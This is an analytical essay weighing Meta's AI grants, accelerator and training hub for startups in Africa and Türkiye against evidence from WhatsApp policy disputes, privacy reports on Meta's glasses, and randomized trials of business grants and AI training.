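Paying for access is usually the cheaper way to begin, so a startup should not choose open weights mainly to save money. Better reasons are that the startup can adapt the model, keep people's bank letters off another company's servers, and carry on if a provider withdraws its model or stops serving the startup's country. That last risk is limited, because several companies sell language models that could summarise a letter, and a careful programmer can often switch between them in a few days. Meta's glasses, however,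 have only one toolkit, which Meta controls, so a startup's platform dependence (its exposure to another company's changes of price, rules or access) is probably greater with the glasses than with the model.

### Businesses that depended on WhatsApp

A cheaper reading aid could work over WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The user would photograph the letter with a phone, send the picture, and get a voice message back. Nobody would need to buy glasses, and many Kenyans already have the app. Radease, one of the 2025 winners, and Sawazisha AI, a finalist in Nairobi that did not win, both offer their services over WhatsApp.

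In October 2025, however, Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect software to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, the terms barred providers of general-purpose AI assistants if the assistant was their main service. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots from WhatsApp. Meta argued that chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had designed for businesses to talk to their customers. Businesses could still use AI for that purpose, so an airline could use a language model to answer questions about flights.

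The reading aid would fall somewhere in between. If it only read letters aloud, it would look like an ordinary service that happens to use AI, but it would start to look like a general assistant if users could also ask it what to reply, and then what to cook for dinner. The terms left it to Meta's discretion to decide which it was. A startup could therefore turn its product into a general assistant in Meta's view by making it more useful, and it would have no independent way of knowing beforehand.

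Competition regulators in Europe objected quickly because Meta has its own assistant in WhatsApp. In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated, and the European Commission opened a case the same month. These proceedings concern European markets, so a founder in Lagos or Nairobi cannot rely on them for protection. Anyone planning to build an AI service on WhatsApp should first read the current terms for their country.

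An earlier South African dispute over access to WhatsApp involved a much more established business, GovChat, which ran a service for citizens to contact public bodies. During the pandemic, people used it to apply for a government relief grant over WhatsApp. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, moved to cut GovChat off from WhatsApp's system for businesses, saying it had broken the terms of use. GovChat went to the Competition Tribunal, which in March 2021 temporarily stopped Meta from removing it.

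A year later the Competition Commission, which investigates such complaints, referred the case to the Tribunal for prosecution. It accused Meta of abusing a dominant position and asked for the maximum penalty. The referral was not a finding that Meta had broken the law. The main case was only starting, some twenty months after the dispute began. GovChat had lawyers, government contracts and a temporary order in its favour. A startup with $20,000 from Meta would have none of these and would probably run out of money well before a tribunal reached a decision.

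This case shows that a government connection does not prevent such a dispute and that legal remedies are slow. It does not show how often Meta removes a business. Many companies use WhatsApp for years without trouble and do not make the news, so a founder who judged the risk from press reports would overestimate it. The WhatsApp terms are stronger evidence of a general risk, because Meta applied them to a whole class of products at once.

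### Who else sees the letter

A reading aid takes pictures of some of people's most private documents, including bank statements, medical results and letters from lawyers. Its users would have good reason to ask who else can see those pictures, as people have been asking about Meta's glasses since February 2026.

That month two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, who labeled footage from the glasses to train Meta's AI systems to interpret it. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, the workers described seeing people's bank details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that the newspapers also interviewed current and former Meta employees.

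Some of this footage may have reached the workers by accident. UploadVR, a news site about virtual reality, explains that the assistant can falsely detect "Hey Meta" and capture a picture the wearer never meant to take. If that picture enters the review process, a stranger may see inside someone's bedroom. The explanation is plausible, but it does not show how many of the recordings were accidental.

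Meta does not deny that people review material from the glasses. It told Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, that it may review what users share with Meta AI to improve its products, as many other companies do, and that it filters the data to remove identifying information. Some workers reported seeing recognisable faces, which conflicts with the claim about filtering. Human review is therefore well established. The most disturbing details rest on workers' testimony, which is serious evidence but does not show how common such footage is.

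A lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 accuses Meta of misleading buyers by promising that its glasses were "designed for privacy, controlled by you". On 31 August the plaintiffs expanded the suit to cover people the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. As Hong points out, nobody has proved the allegations in court, and Meta has said it will fight them.

The Oversight Lab petitioned Kenya's data protection commissioner on 6 March. By the end of the month, the commissioner's office had confirmed that it was investigating the glasses and the training of Meta's AI, and had promised to publish its findings, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that Britain's data regulator called the allegations "concerning" and wrote to Meta for information, and that Italy's regulator had sent the company questions earlier.

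Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish reports, and 1,108 employees received redundancy notices on 16 April. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. The timing alone cannot show whether the workers lost their jobs because some of them had spoken to journalists. Either way, far more people in Nairobi lost work when this one contract ended than the new fund could plausibly employ across all seven countries. Meta was Sama's customer rather than its platform, but relying heavily on one large company carried much the same danger.

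The Swedish reports concern material that users had given to Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. The reading aid would instead receive pictures on the phone through the toolkit, and its developer would decide whether they stay there or go to a server. A company that recognised and summarised the text on the phone could honestly promise its users that no employee would read their letters. If it sent the pictures to a model on someone else's server, it would have to find out what that provider keeps and who may look at it.

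This would not help the people around the user. A blind person in a clinic's waiting room might point the camera at a form and catch several patients in the background. The glasses have a small light that comes on during recording, and the camera will not work if someone covers the light, according to Carleton University in Canada. European regulators have criticised the light as too small to notice. It also only warns strangers who know what it means, and they are less likely to know in a country where hardly anyone has seen the glasses.

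Meta's camera-free model of September 2026 costs $349, and Ray-Ban's audio glasses are due in South Africa in 2027. Both avoid the objection about filming, but neither would work for the reading aid, which needs a camera to capture the letter. Many of the best ideas for accessibility also need a camera, because a product that describes the world to a blind person has to record some of it.

Founders can also expect rules on the glasses to tighten. The day after South African sales began, TechCentral's *The world is getting nervous about smart glasses* (2026) reported bans, court action and criminal investigations in several parts of the world. Schools, courts and hospitals hand out a lot of paperwork, so the reading aid would be much less useful if they banned camera glasses. They might exempt blind visitors, but the company could not assume so.

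### What Meta gets from the grants

Critics can reasonably argue that programmes like this one serve Meta first. Grantees have to use its products, so the money pays for apps that make those products more attractive. Hürriyet Daily News describes the glasses as a possible "easy entry point" to Meta's AI software, and Zuckerberg expects most of the nearly two billion people who wear glasses to move to AI glasses in the coming years. A Kiswahili reading aid would give some of them a reason to switch, and Meta would not have had to develop it. The South African launch also came soon after the summit, so the two at least complemented each other.

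The other part of the case concerns governments. Meta's policy staff speak for its African programmes, and ministries are often its partners. Meta had particular reason to want the Nigerian government's goodwill. The country's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined it $220 million in July 2024, largely over its treatment of Nigerian users' data, and a tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025. Nigeria's data protection commission fined it another $32.8 million in February 2025, in a case that Meta later settled. The first fine was more than 300 times the size of the new fund, so Meta might consider the grants worthwhile if they made officials even slightly more sympathetic.

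The timing only partly fits this account. Meta launched its accelerator in Nigeria two months after the tribunal's decision, but it also launched it in Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Its worldwide Llama grants began in October 2023, before the Nigerian fines. The regulators that punished Meta are separate from the communications ministry that helped run the Nigerian academy, and there is no sign that the academy made the regulators more lenient. Good relations with governments are probably one of several motives, but the available evidence does not show how much weight Meta gives each.

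Wanting to sell glasses doesn't fully explain the programme either. If quick sales were the main purpose, Meta probably would not have chosen five countries where it does not yet officially support the glasses. It may be preparing to enter those markets, or it may have based the list on how it already groups countries into regions, without thinking much about the glasses. Product managers and policy staff in a company that size can also want different things from the same programme.

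A founder might reply that none of this matters much. Cash that a company never has to repay pays the same wages whatever the donor hoped to gain. The toolkit and Llama's weights are free to download, and an invitation to pitch in Istanbul may lead to an investor who has no interest in Meta. Firms commonly support outside developers to help their own products, and the developers often benefit too. A blind woman in Mombasa who can read her own post for the first time benefits even if Meta mentions her in an advertisement.

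I find this reply mostly convincing, but it leaves out the cost of the conditions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer costs $2,500 a month and the glasses version of the reading aid takes four months to build. Half of a $20,000 award would then pay for a version that hardly anyone in Kenya could use yet. The whole award is a gain if the founder would have built that version anyway, but if they would otherwise have spent those months on a phone app in Kiswahili, the grant has moved the work away from the people it could have reached soonest.

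The founder can limit this problem by keeping the software that reads the letter separate from the software that connects to the glasses. The same app could then take its picture from a phone's camera, Meta's glasses or another company's glasses. Meta would get the product it paid for, and the startup could still sell the app in Nairobi if Meta never officially released the glasses there.

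## What experiments show about cash grants to young firms

The closest experiment to Meta's fund took place in Nigeria. In 2012 the government chose most of the winners of a business competition by lottery, which removed the selection effect that makes the success stories from Meta's own contests hard to interpret. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, followed the entrants for five years.

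### Nigeria's $50,000 grants

The competition was Youth Enterprise With Innovation in Nigeria, or YouWiN!, and it was open to Nigerians aged 40 or younger who wanted to start a business or expand one. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, describes how the organisers chose winners from 23,844 applications. They offered the best 6,000 applicants a four-day course in writing a business plan, received 4,510 plans, and asked judges to choose 2,400 semi-finalists. Of these, 480 won on merit. The organisers then dropped the weakest plans and held a lottery among the remaining 1,841 semi-finalists. McKenzie compared the 729 lottery winners with the 1,112 losers.

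The lottery also had a political purpose. Nigerians might have suspected judges of favouring applicants with the right party or ethnic ties, but they had less reason to suspect a random draw.

Winners received just under $50,000 on average, in four instalments. The first was about a tenth of the award, and the second, about 45%, paid for equipment and running costs. To get the third, a company had to reach a quarter of its own first-year sales target and employ a set number of people, which averaged 3.7 across companies. The fourth required 40% of the sales target and an average of 5.5 workers. The organisers kept these requirements low, and 97% of winners collected all four payments.

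Three years after applying, 54% of the losing applicants who had proposed a new business were running one. Winning a grant raised that share by 37 percentage points, to about 91%. The table gives the main results for the lottery group.

| Outcome | Losers after 3 years | Effect of winning | Losers after 5 years | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a business (new ventures) | 54% | +37 points | 53% | +24 points |
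| Running a business (existing firms) | 76% | +20 points | 76% | +10 points |
| Workers (new ventures) | 3.8 | +5.2 | 3.8 | +2.6 |
| Workers (existing firms) | 5.6 | +4.4 | 5.2 | +3.0 |
| Ten or more workers (new ventures) | 11% | +23 points | 12% | +11 points |
| Ten or more workers (existing firms) | 17% | +21 points | 15% | +13 points |

The five-year survey took place in 2016, during Nigeria's worst economic performance in thirty years. The effects were smaller by then, but they were still present about three years after the payments ended.

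The results for sales and profits are less certain, because a few very profitable companies can change the average a lot. After three years, existing firms that had won were selling about 349,000 naira more a month than the losers' average of 510,000. For new ventures, the gain in average sales was too small to distinguish from chance. McKenzie's estimates of the increase in profits range from 17% to 60% for new ventures and from 17% to 36% for existing firms. In both groups, the effect on average profits in year three could be due to chance, but measures that give less weight to the most profitable companies show clear gains.

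INCLUDE, a research platform on African development, urged caution about an earlier draft of the study because winners might have exaggerated their success to interviewers or taken customers from other firms, and the gains might not last. McKenzie's final paper answers the first objection fairly well. Interviewers counted the workers they could see, and winners had about three times as many as losers among new firms and nearly twice as many among existing ones. The five-year survey partly answers the objection that the gains might not last. The evidence on customers is weaker. Winners were no more likely than losers to cut their prices, which suggests that they weren't simply undercutting rivals, but McKenzie had no detailed data on firms outside the competition.

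### Do smaller grants work?

Meta's past awards in Africa were much smaller than $50,000, so a newer trial in Kenya is more useful on grant size. It was part of MbeleNaBiz, a business plan competition that drew more than 12,000 applications from Kenyans aged 18 to 35. Campos, Safir and colleagues built two experiments into the competition and reported them in *Selection or More Capital* (2026). McKenzie, one of the team, explained the experiments in Development Impact's *Creating Jobs Through a Business Plan Competition*.

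The organisers screened out about a quarter of the proposals. They then put some applicants on a quick route, where anyone who submitted a business plan online entered a lottery for $9,000. Others took a longer route, where judges scored the plans and only the best 750 entered a lottery. Of those 750, a third received $36,000, a third $9,000 and a third nothing.

In the first year, the $36,000 winners employed about five more people than the losers, while the $9,000 winners from the longer route employed 2.6 more. After three years, the gains were 2.6 workers for the larger grant and 2.0 for the smaller one, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger grant raised monthly profits by $211 and the smaller one by $183. Companies with $36,000 had spent much of it on rent, materials and wages, which made them bigger for a while before they shrank again.

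Winners from the quick route did worse than the other $9,000 winners. They hired as many people at first, but most of those jobs disappeared, and their sales and profits hardly improved. The final survey ran from July 2024 to March 2025 (Koffka, Campos and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Selection or More Capital*), so the evidence is recent, and it comes from one of Meta's seven countries.

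The Kenyan result also conflicts slightly with the Nigerian study, where winners who received more money grew larger. But the Nigerian organisers based each award on the company's plans, so companies that would have grown more anyway may have received the bigger awards. The Kenyan team assigned the amounts by lottery, so their result is a better guide to the effect of grant size.

The Kenyan grants cost $13.5 million, or about $10,300 for each of the 1,313 extra jobs that existed after three years. McKenzie calculated that the same money, given only in $9,000 grants to firms like those from the longer route, could have produced 3,042 jobs at about $4,400 each. YouWiN! cost $8,538 per job, including administration. At the two Kenyan rates, Meta's $700,000 would create roughly 70 to 160 lasting jobs across all seven countries.

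The World Bank's publicity for the Kenyan programme, *From Grant to Growth* (2025), profiles a glass recycler in Nairobi that received $36,000, grew from 60 to 140 employees in five years and tripled its revenue. It also says the 750 grants created more than 3,000 jobs, over twice the trial's figure. The two counts could both be right, since many of the jobs did not last and some of the firms would have hired without a grant. McKenzie found a similar gap in Nigeria, where most winners reported more employees to the programme that was paying them than to his interviewers. If Meta publishes a jobs figure in 2028, its meaning will depend on whether the grantees supplied it and whether it excludes jobs that would have existed without the grants.

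Even $1,000 may be enough to help someone start a business. In *Aspire*, Fafchamps and Quinn (2017) gave that amount to winners of a competition for aspiring entrepreneurs in several African countries. Committees of established business owners each ranked twelve candidates and chose one winner. Six months later, the winners were about 33 percentage points more likely to be self-employed than the two runners-up in each committee, and had on average two more permanent employees. In an earlier version of the paper, Fafchamps and Quinn estimated the gain in profit at about $150 a month, which over a year would repay the $1,000 and leave another $800.

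This is weaker evidence than the Nigerian and Kenyan results. There were only 39 winners, six months is a short time, and the committees had preferred the winners to the runners-up, so part of the difference could again be the selection effect. The size of that part depends on how well judges can recognise a future success.

### How well judges choose

Expert judges are not very good at predicting which young firms will succeed, at least among applicants who have already passed a first screening. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, compared judges' scores for YouWiN! business plans with what became of the companies three years later. The judges were 20 experts in business and entrepreneurship, half from an institution linked to Lagos Business School and half from the accounting firm PwC. They trained on sample plans and then scored each real plan on ten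 criteria. Their scores did not predict which companies would survive, employ more people, sell more or make more profit.

Among the winners still in business, a firm near the top of the size range had 20 employees, while one near the bottom had four. The judges couldn't tell beforehand which firms would end up larger.

Machine learning did little better. McKenzie and Sansone gave three standard methods 566 pieces of information about each applicant, from age and education to whether they had typed the application in capital letters. The predictions were about as accurate as those from simple models that used a handful of characteristics, such as the founder's age, sex and score on a reasoning test. Even the best models identified only about 20% of the companies that ended up in the top tenth, compared with the 10% or so that would be found by picking a tenth of the companies at random.

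The Nigerian judges read anonymous documents, whereas Meta's judges in Nairobi met the founders and could ask questions. McKenzie and Sansone concluded that anonymity was not the main reason the Nigerian judges predicted poorly. They also cite a smaller study in Ghana in which judges' opinions had some predictive power, so the Nigerian result may not hold everywhere.

The Kenyan trial shows that selection can still matter. Judges there may not have known which of the best 750 applicants would do well, but the grants had more lasting effects in that group than among those who took the quick route. McKenzie interprets this to mean that judges can identify a promising pool without being able to rank its members. For Meta, this would mean taking care over the shortlist and worrying less about the final choice. Knowing which two of the ten Nairobi finalists won, for instance, does little to help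 an outsider predict which of the ten will be the largest company in 2029.

### Research grants in the United States

The African trials mostly concern ordinary businesses such as farms, shops and small factories. Companies that develop new technology are closer to Meta's intended applicants, and the best-known study of grants to them is by Sabrina Howell, an American economist. She studied the US Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms to develop new products.

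Officials there ranked the applicants in each competition rather than holding a lottery. Howell (2019) used rankings from 1995 to 2013 to compare firms just above the award line with firms just below it. Meta could make a similar comparison using the scores from its American programme. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works only if officials did not move the line to let in a favourite. Its results apply mainly to firms near the line, because the top-ranked applicant might have gained more or less from the money.

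*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) reports that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital (money from investors who buy shares in young companies), from 10% to 19%. The final paper, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue, with stronger effects for firms that had more trouble finding money.

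These early grants were worth $150,000 in the later years of the data, which is small by American standards but seven and a half times Meta's 2025 Llama grant. Firms that completed this first phase could apply for a second, larger grant. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her work, reports that the second phase had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40% of first-phase winners did not apply for the second, and Howell found signs that these were the stronger firms.

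In both Howell's study and the Kenyan one, the first, smaller sum produced most of the benefit. This is a reason for Meta to prefer many modest awards to three of $200,000, but not a decisive one, because some projects are worthless until they are complete. An app for the glasses may be such a project. The Kenyan researchers looked for investments of this kind and found few, but most of their entrants were not writing software for a new device.

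### What a grant from Meta could change

A grant might help a company in several ways, and Meta's conditions would affect each of them differently.

The simplest explanation is that the grants relieved a lack of capital. As McKenzie points out, if an owner could already borrow for every worthwhile investment, a grant should make the owner richer without changing how the company operates. Nigerian founders were not in that position, since fewer than one in ten of those with existing firms in the lottery had ever had a formal loan for the business. The winners bought equipment and stock and hired people. They did not gain more mentors, business contacts or confidence than the losers, so the money itself seems to have made the difference.

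A small grant from Meta could work in the same way, provided the company is free to spend it on what it lacks. McKenzie's analysis of the Nigerian instalments found that the gains lasted after the final payment, and that about three quarters of the winners employed more people than the terms required. Payment conditions could still cause problems, because they make an activity more profitable only for a while, and in theory the company should drop it after the last payment. The Nigerian conditions required companies to make sales and hire staff, which a growing business wants to do anyway.

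Meta requires startups to build with its products. The theory predicts that a startup with no other reason to use the glasses will build the app, collect the money and then abandon the app.

In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues compare two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran at the same time. One specified the technology the Air Force wanted, and the other invited firms to propose their own ideas. The open awards did more to get new technology into use. Meta's fund falls between the two because it specifies the tools but lets applicants choose the idea. Requiring glasses would make it less open.

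A grant could also act as a signal, by persuading investors that experts have examined and approved of a company. ITIF (2017), an American technology policy think tank, gave this as one of two reasons why the energy grants attracted venture capital, but Howell herself concluded that signalling probably was not a reason. Santoleri et al. tested the idea more directly in Europe, where applicants that received an official mark of quality but no money did no better afterwards. In Nigeria, winning did very little to bring in outside money. New ventures that won were 2.6 percentage points more likely to receive equity investment in the second year, but this gain had disappeared by the third.

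Meta's name might impress a foreign investor who has never heard of the startup more than a ministry's would, and none of these studies rules that out. But an investor who knows how poorly judges predict success has little reason to be impressed by a prize, and a founder shouldn't accept a small award mainly for the sponsor's name.

The other reason ITIF gave has better support. In Howell's words, the grant pays for "proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology". An investor who doubts that software can read a Kiswahili bank letter aloud will learn more from trying it than from a certificate. A few thousand dollars can support a small team while it builds such a prototype, particularly now that AI coding assistants do much of the programming. Paying for a prototype is probably the most useful thing a small grant from Meta could do for a technology startup.

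But a prototype reassures investors only about what it tests. Showing that an app works on the glasses would not reassure an investor whose main worry is whether it could find customers in Nairobi.

### What 28 winners could prove

Suppose Meta gives 28 awards of $25,000 and later wants to know whether they helped. It finds 28 losers who were just as promising and checks after three years which companies still exist. Suppose also that half would survive without a grant. The smallest difference in survival that this comparison could reliably detect is about

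2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 28) ≈ 0.37, or 37 percentage points.

The part under the square root measures how much the difference between the two survival rates varies by chance. Each company either survives or fails, so the variance for one company is the chance of survival times the chance of failure, here 0.5 × 0.5. Dividing by the 28 companies in each group gives the variance of one group's survival rate, which is smaller in larger groups because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The 2 accounts for chance in both groups. The square root is about 0.13, so even if the grants did nothing, the two survival rates would often differ by about 13 percentage points.

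The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 limits the chance that a grant with no effect will appear to have one to 5%. The 0.84 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Both standards are common conventions, and researchers can choose others.

If 14 of the 28 losers were still in business, Meta would need to expect about 24 or 25 of the winners to survive for the comparison to be worth relying on. The $50,000 grants in Nigeria had an effect of this size on new ventures. Their effect on existing firms was about 20 percentage points, which Meta would miss roughly two times out of three with 28 companies in each group. Meta could then truthfully report that it had found no significant effect, even though the grants had saved five or six companies.

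| Companies in each group | Smallest reliably detectable difference | Winners' survival needed if half the losers survive |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 53 points | Impossible, since it would exceed 100% |
| 28 | 37 points | 87% |
| 98 | 20 points | 70% |
| 392 | 10 points | 60% |

Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many companies. Meta can't afford 392 awards of a useful size, but it could follow more losing applicants for only the cost of surveying them. With 28 winners and 280 losing applicants, the smallest detectable difference falls from 37 points to about 28. Adding more losing applicants after that hardly helps, because chance variation among the 28 winners keeps the smallest detectable difference from falling below about 26 points.

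Companies that can't be reached for follow-up would add to the uncertainty. In the three-year YouWiN! survey, 87% of winners responded but only 80.5% of losers, who had less reason to stay in touch. If Meta lost contact with five of its 28 losers and found 14 of the others still in business, the losers' survival rate could be anywhere from 50% to 68%.

Measuring profits instead of survival would not make the comparison reliable. McKenzie could not establish the three-year effect on average profits with about 1,500 companies, so a study of 56 would have no realistic chance of doing so. Combining several years of awards, or pooling Meta's results with those of similar programmes, would help more. Fafchamps and Quinn pooled competitions in different countries for this reason, but still had only 39 winners.

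The formula also works only if the losers were as promising as the winners. The surest way for Meta to ensure this is to copy YouWiN! and draw the winners by lottery from a good shortlist, for example 28 from 56. Judges rank semi-finalists so badly that the winners would probably be almost as good. Meta might still refuse, because it wants particular apps for its glasses and a lottery might not pick them.

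### From poultry farms to AI startups

None of these studies focuses on technology startups in Africa. Agriculture was the largest sector among the YouWiN! winners, with many poultry and catfish farms. IT and computer services firms made up 17% of the winners with existing businesses and 7% of those with new ones. Many of them built websites, repaired computers or taught computer courses, and McKenzie's main results combine them with all the other sectors. The Kenyan entrants included farmers, traders, manufacturers and some technology firms. Howell's firms were developing new technology, but they were in the United States, where venture capital is far easier to find.

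Talented founders in these countries lack money and can use it well, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI startups. Banks are as reluctant to lend to a programmer in Lagos as to a fish farmer, and the programmer may have less to offer as security. The effects on survival are less certain to carry over. A farmer who buys ponds and pumps still has them three years later, while an AI startup would spend most of its grant on wages and computing. It would be left with software, which can lose much of its value if a new general-purpose model does the same job for free.

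The job figures probably apply least well to AI startups. Three people with good software can serve thousands of customers without hiring anyone, so an AI startup could succeed while creating few jobs. My estimate of 70 to 160 jobs from the $700,000 may therefore be too high even if the companies do well. Revenue or the number of regular users would be a fairer measure of success, as long as Meta recorded both before paying out the money.

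A grant's effect also depends on its size relative to the company. The largest YouWiN! award equalled two years of sales for the average existing firm in the lottery, and more than six years for the typical one. An award of $20,000 could be as significant for a Nairobi startup with few customers, but would make little difference to an established company. The Nigerian grants also improved business survival most among applicants who had not yet started a business. If Meta requires an established audience, as it did for its largest American awards, it will exclude founders at that stage.

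## The learning hub and what experiments show about AI training

The AI Impact Hub is meant for far more people than the grant. AfriqueITNews lists three tracks: AI Academy, AI Literacy and AI for small and medium-sized businesses.

The AI Academy track shares its name with the free academies Meta ran in three African countries in 2026. The Kenyan academy was for students, developers and startups, according to Wakoba. The hub may simply combine these courses and extend them to the other four countries.

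AI Literacy is presumably for the general public. Courses with that title usually explain what AI systems can do, how to phrase a request and why to check the answer. A typical student might be a clerk who has a chatbot on her phone but doesn't know that it can invent a legal reference.

The best guide to the small-business track is a programme Meta already supports in Türkiye with the trade ministry, the national union of chambers of commerce and the non-profit Habitat Association. Cakır (2026), who announced the programme for Habitat, promises that it will help small firms bring AI into their work. The first two topics listed are how to improve advertising campaigns and advertisements with Advantage+, Meta's software for automating ads. Such a course might well increase a small firm's sales, but it would teach the owner more about buying advertising from Meta than about AI.

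Meta does not appear to have announced the hub's languages, price, certificates or partners. Language may matter most, because a course in English would suit many developers in Lagos and Nairobi but exclude most shopkeepers in Egypt and Türkiye, and quite a few in northern Nigeria.

### Five million people in three years

Meta's target for the hub is five million people in three years, or about 4,600 a day. This Is Digital, Meta's partner in Kenya, had trained just over 800 people before the Nairobi academy opened. The hub would have to match that total about every four hours, so most people will have to learn online, without a teacher. The target is still less than 1% of the roughly 600 million people who live in the seven countries.

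A week after the Istanbul summit, Türkiye's technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said that AI literacy workshops in all 81 provinces would reach five million citizens in two years, according to Sabah's *Bakan Kacır açıkladı! 81 ilde yapay zeka okuryazarlığı atölyeleri kuruluyor* (2026). Meta wants to train the same number of people across seven countries, over a longer period. Kacır also gave separate targets of 10,000 advanced specialists and 100,000 professionals who can apply AI, which makes the plan a little easier to judge.

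Google's goal for the Middle East and North Africa is more modest. *AI Opportunity Initiative for MENA to Make Benefits of AI More Accessible* describes Google's aim to give half a million people AI skills within two years and its plan to provide $15 million in charitable funding for organisations in the region. If all of that money went on training, that would be $30 per person. At the same rate, Meta's target would cost $150 million. But showing a recorded lesson to one more person costs almost nothing, so Meta could spend far less if it counts people who have only watched a video.

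It isn't clear whom Meta will count toward the hub's goal of five million people. AfriqueITNews writes that the hub aims to train ("former") them, while Camara writes that it aims to reach ("toucher") them. The difference may only be one of translation, but people who register for a course and never open it have arguably been reached without being trained.

Most people who register for free online courses don't finish them. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) studied the courses that Harvard and MIT had offered since 2012. About 52% of those who registered never looked at the course material. In 2017–18, just over 3% of participants finished, down from nearly 6% three years earlier. *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (Jordan, 2015) covered a wider range of courses and found a median completion rate of 12.6%, with some courses below 1% and others above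 50%.

The table applies these rates to Meta's target.

| What counts as trained | Result if five million register | Registrations needed for five million |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | 5 million | 5 million |
| Opening the course | 2.4 million | 10.4 million |
| Finishing, at Jordan's median rate | 630,000 | 40 million |
| Finishing, at the Harvard and MIT rate | 157,000 | 160 million |

The hub could do better than the last two rows suggest. University courses often last for weeks, and Jordan found that people were more likely to finish shorter ones. Most students might finish a one-hour course on how to check a chatbot's answers. Certificates could help too, especially if employers recognise them. In the Harvard and MIT data, 46% of those who paid for a verified certificate finished, although people who pay are probably more determined to begin with.

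Counting registrations would also count some people more than once. Harvard and MIT had 12.7 million registrations from 5.6 million learners. At that ratio, Meta could report five million registrations after teaching about 2.2 million people.

Completing a course is an imperfect measure of learning. A programmer might watch one lesson on connecting a model to a database, use it the same afternoon and never return, while someone else might click through every page for the certificate and remember nothing. The most useful number would be how many people can do something three months after the course that they couldn't do before it, and Meta could estimate that by testing a few thousand of them.

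Asking graduates whether they use AI would be a poor way to measure what a course taught them. When it launched a similar academy for small businesses in Asia and the Pacific, Meta (2026) cited a Deloitte survey of six economies in which 78% of firms already used at least one AI tool. If the same were true in Nairobi, nearly four in five graduates could report using AI even if the course had taught them nothing.

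### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The best-known experiment on AI and small businesses in Africa took place in Kenya, one of the hub's seven countries. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners could describe a problem, such as falling sales, and get suggestions. The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

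The experiment lasted five months and involved 640 entrepreneurs, according to the working paper by Otis and colleagues. A later summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gives the number as "over 300", which may include only the owners who received the adviser.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit, but results differed between owners. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar businesses without it, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from zero.

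The gap between the groups, more than 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread around their average), is better established than either group's figure alone. The estimated loss for weaker businesses was about 8% in the working paper by Otis and colleagues and nearly 10% in the journal version.

Surprisingly, strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. Their results differed because they chose to act on different parts of it.

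Suppose the adviser offers a shopkeeper five ideas, one of which is to cut prices by 10%. She buys a bag of rice for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, so she earns 20 on each bag. After the cut she earns 10, so she has to sell twice as many bags to earn the same amount. An owner who knows her margins will probably reject the idea and try another, but one who has never worked them out may cut her prices and earn less that month despite having more customers.

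If this is roughly what happened, the weaker owners needed to know which suggestions to reject, and a course on writing better prompts would not have helped them much. The small-business track could teach this, for example by having owners calculate a margin before they change a price, or try an idea on one product for a week. Business training has long taught these lessons, and AI makes them more useful because it gives owners many more ideas to choose from.

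GPT-4 is an old model, so the 10% loss shouldn't be read as a forecast for 2027. Current models are far better at working through a set of accounts. One could prompt the shopkeeper for the price she pays for rice and do the calculation for her, and might then recommend one good idea instead of five plausible ones. The owner still has to supply honest figures and decide whether to follow the advice, and a better model can only partly help with either.

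### Should owners learn the skill or hire it?

Business training is based on the assumption that the owner is the right person to learn. For example, a tailor in Lagos who wants more customers takes a marketing course and then does the marketing in the evening, after a day of sewing. Anderson and McKenzie (2022) tested that assumption in an experiment with small Nigerian firms, reported in *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*. McKenzie also ran the study of the YouWiN! grants.

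They randomly assigned firms to one of four kinds of help or to a comparison group that received none. Some owners took business training, and others got individual advice from a consultant. The programme helped a third group of firms hire a worker with finance or marketing skills, and connected a fourth with an outside specialist who did those tasks for them.

Hiring a worker or paying a specialist gave better results than training the owner, and did at least as well as consulting at half the cost. Over two years, firms that did either improved their digital marketing, innovated more and increased their sales and profits faster.

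This raises doubts about a track that teaches owners to run their own advertising campaigns, because digital marketing was one of the areas where the Nigerian firms improved when someone else did the work. A marketing student might be able to set up a campaign in two hours for a tailor who would otherwise spend ten on an Advantage+ course.

Training can still help firms. McKenzie (2021), in *Small Business Training to Improve Management Practices in Developing Countries*, combined the results of many trials and found that training raised sales and profits by 5% to 10% on average. Most of those programmes taught people in classrooms. An online course without a teacher may well achieve less, but it is much cheaper. If a specialist costs $2,000 per firm and an online course costs $2, the course can be a good use of money even if it helps each firm only a hundredth as much. The Nigerian trial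 shows which kind of help was better for a firm, but a programme for five million people can't afford a specialist for everyone.

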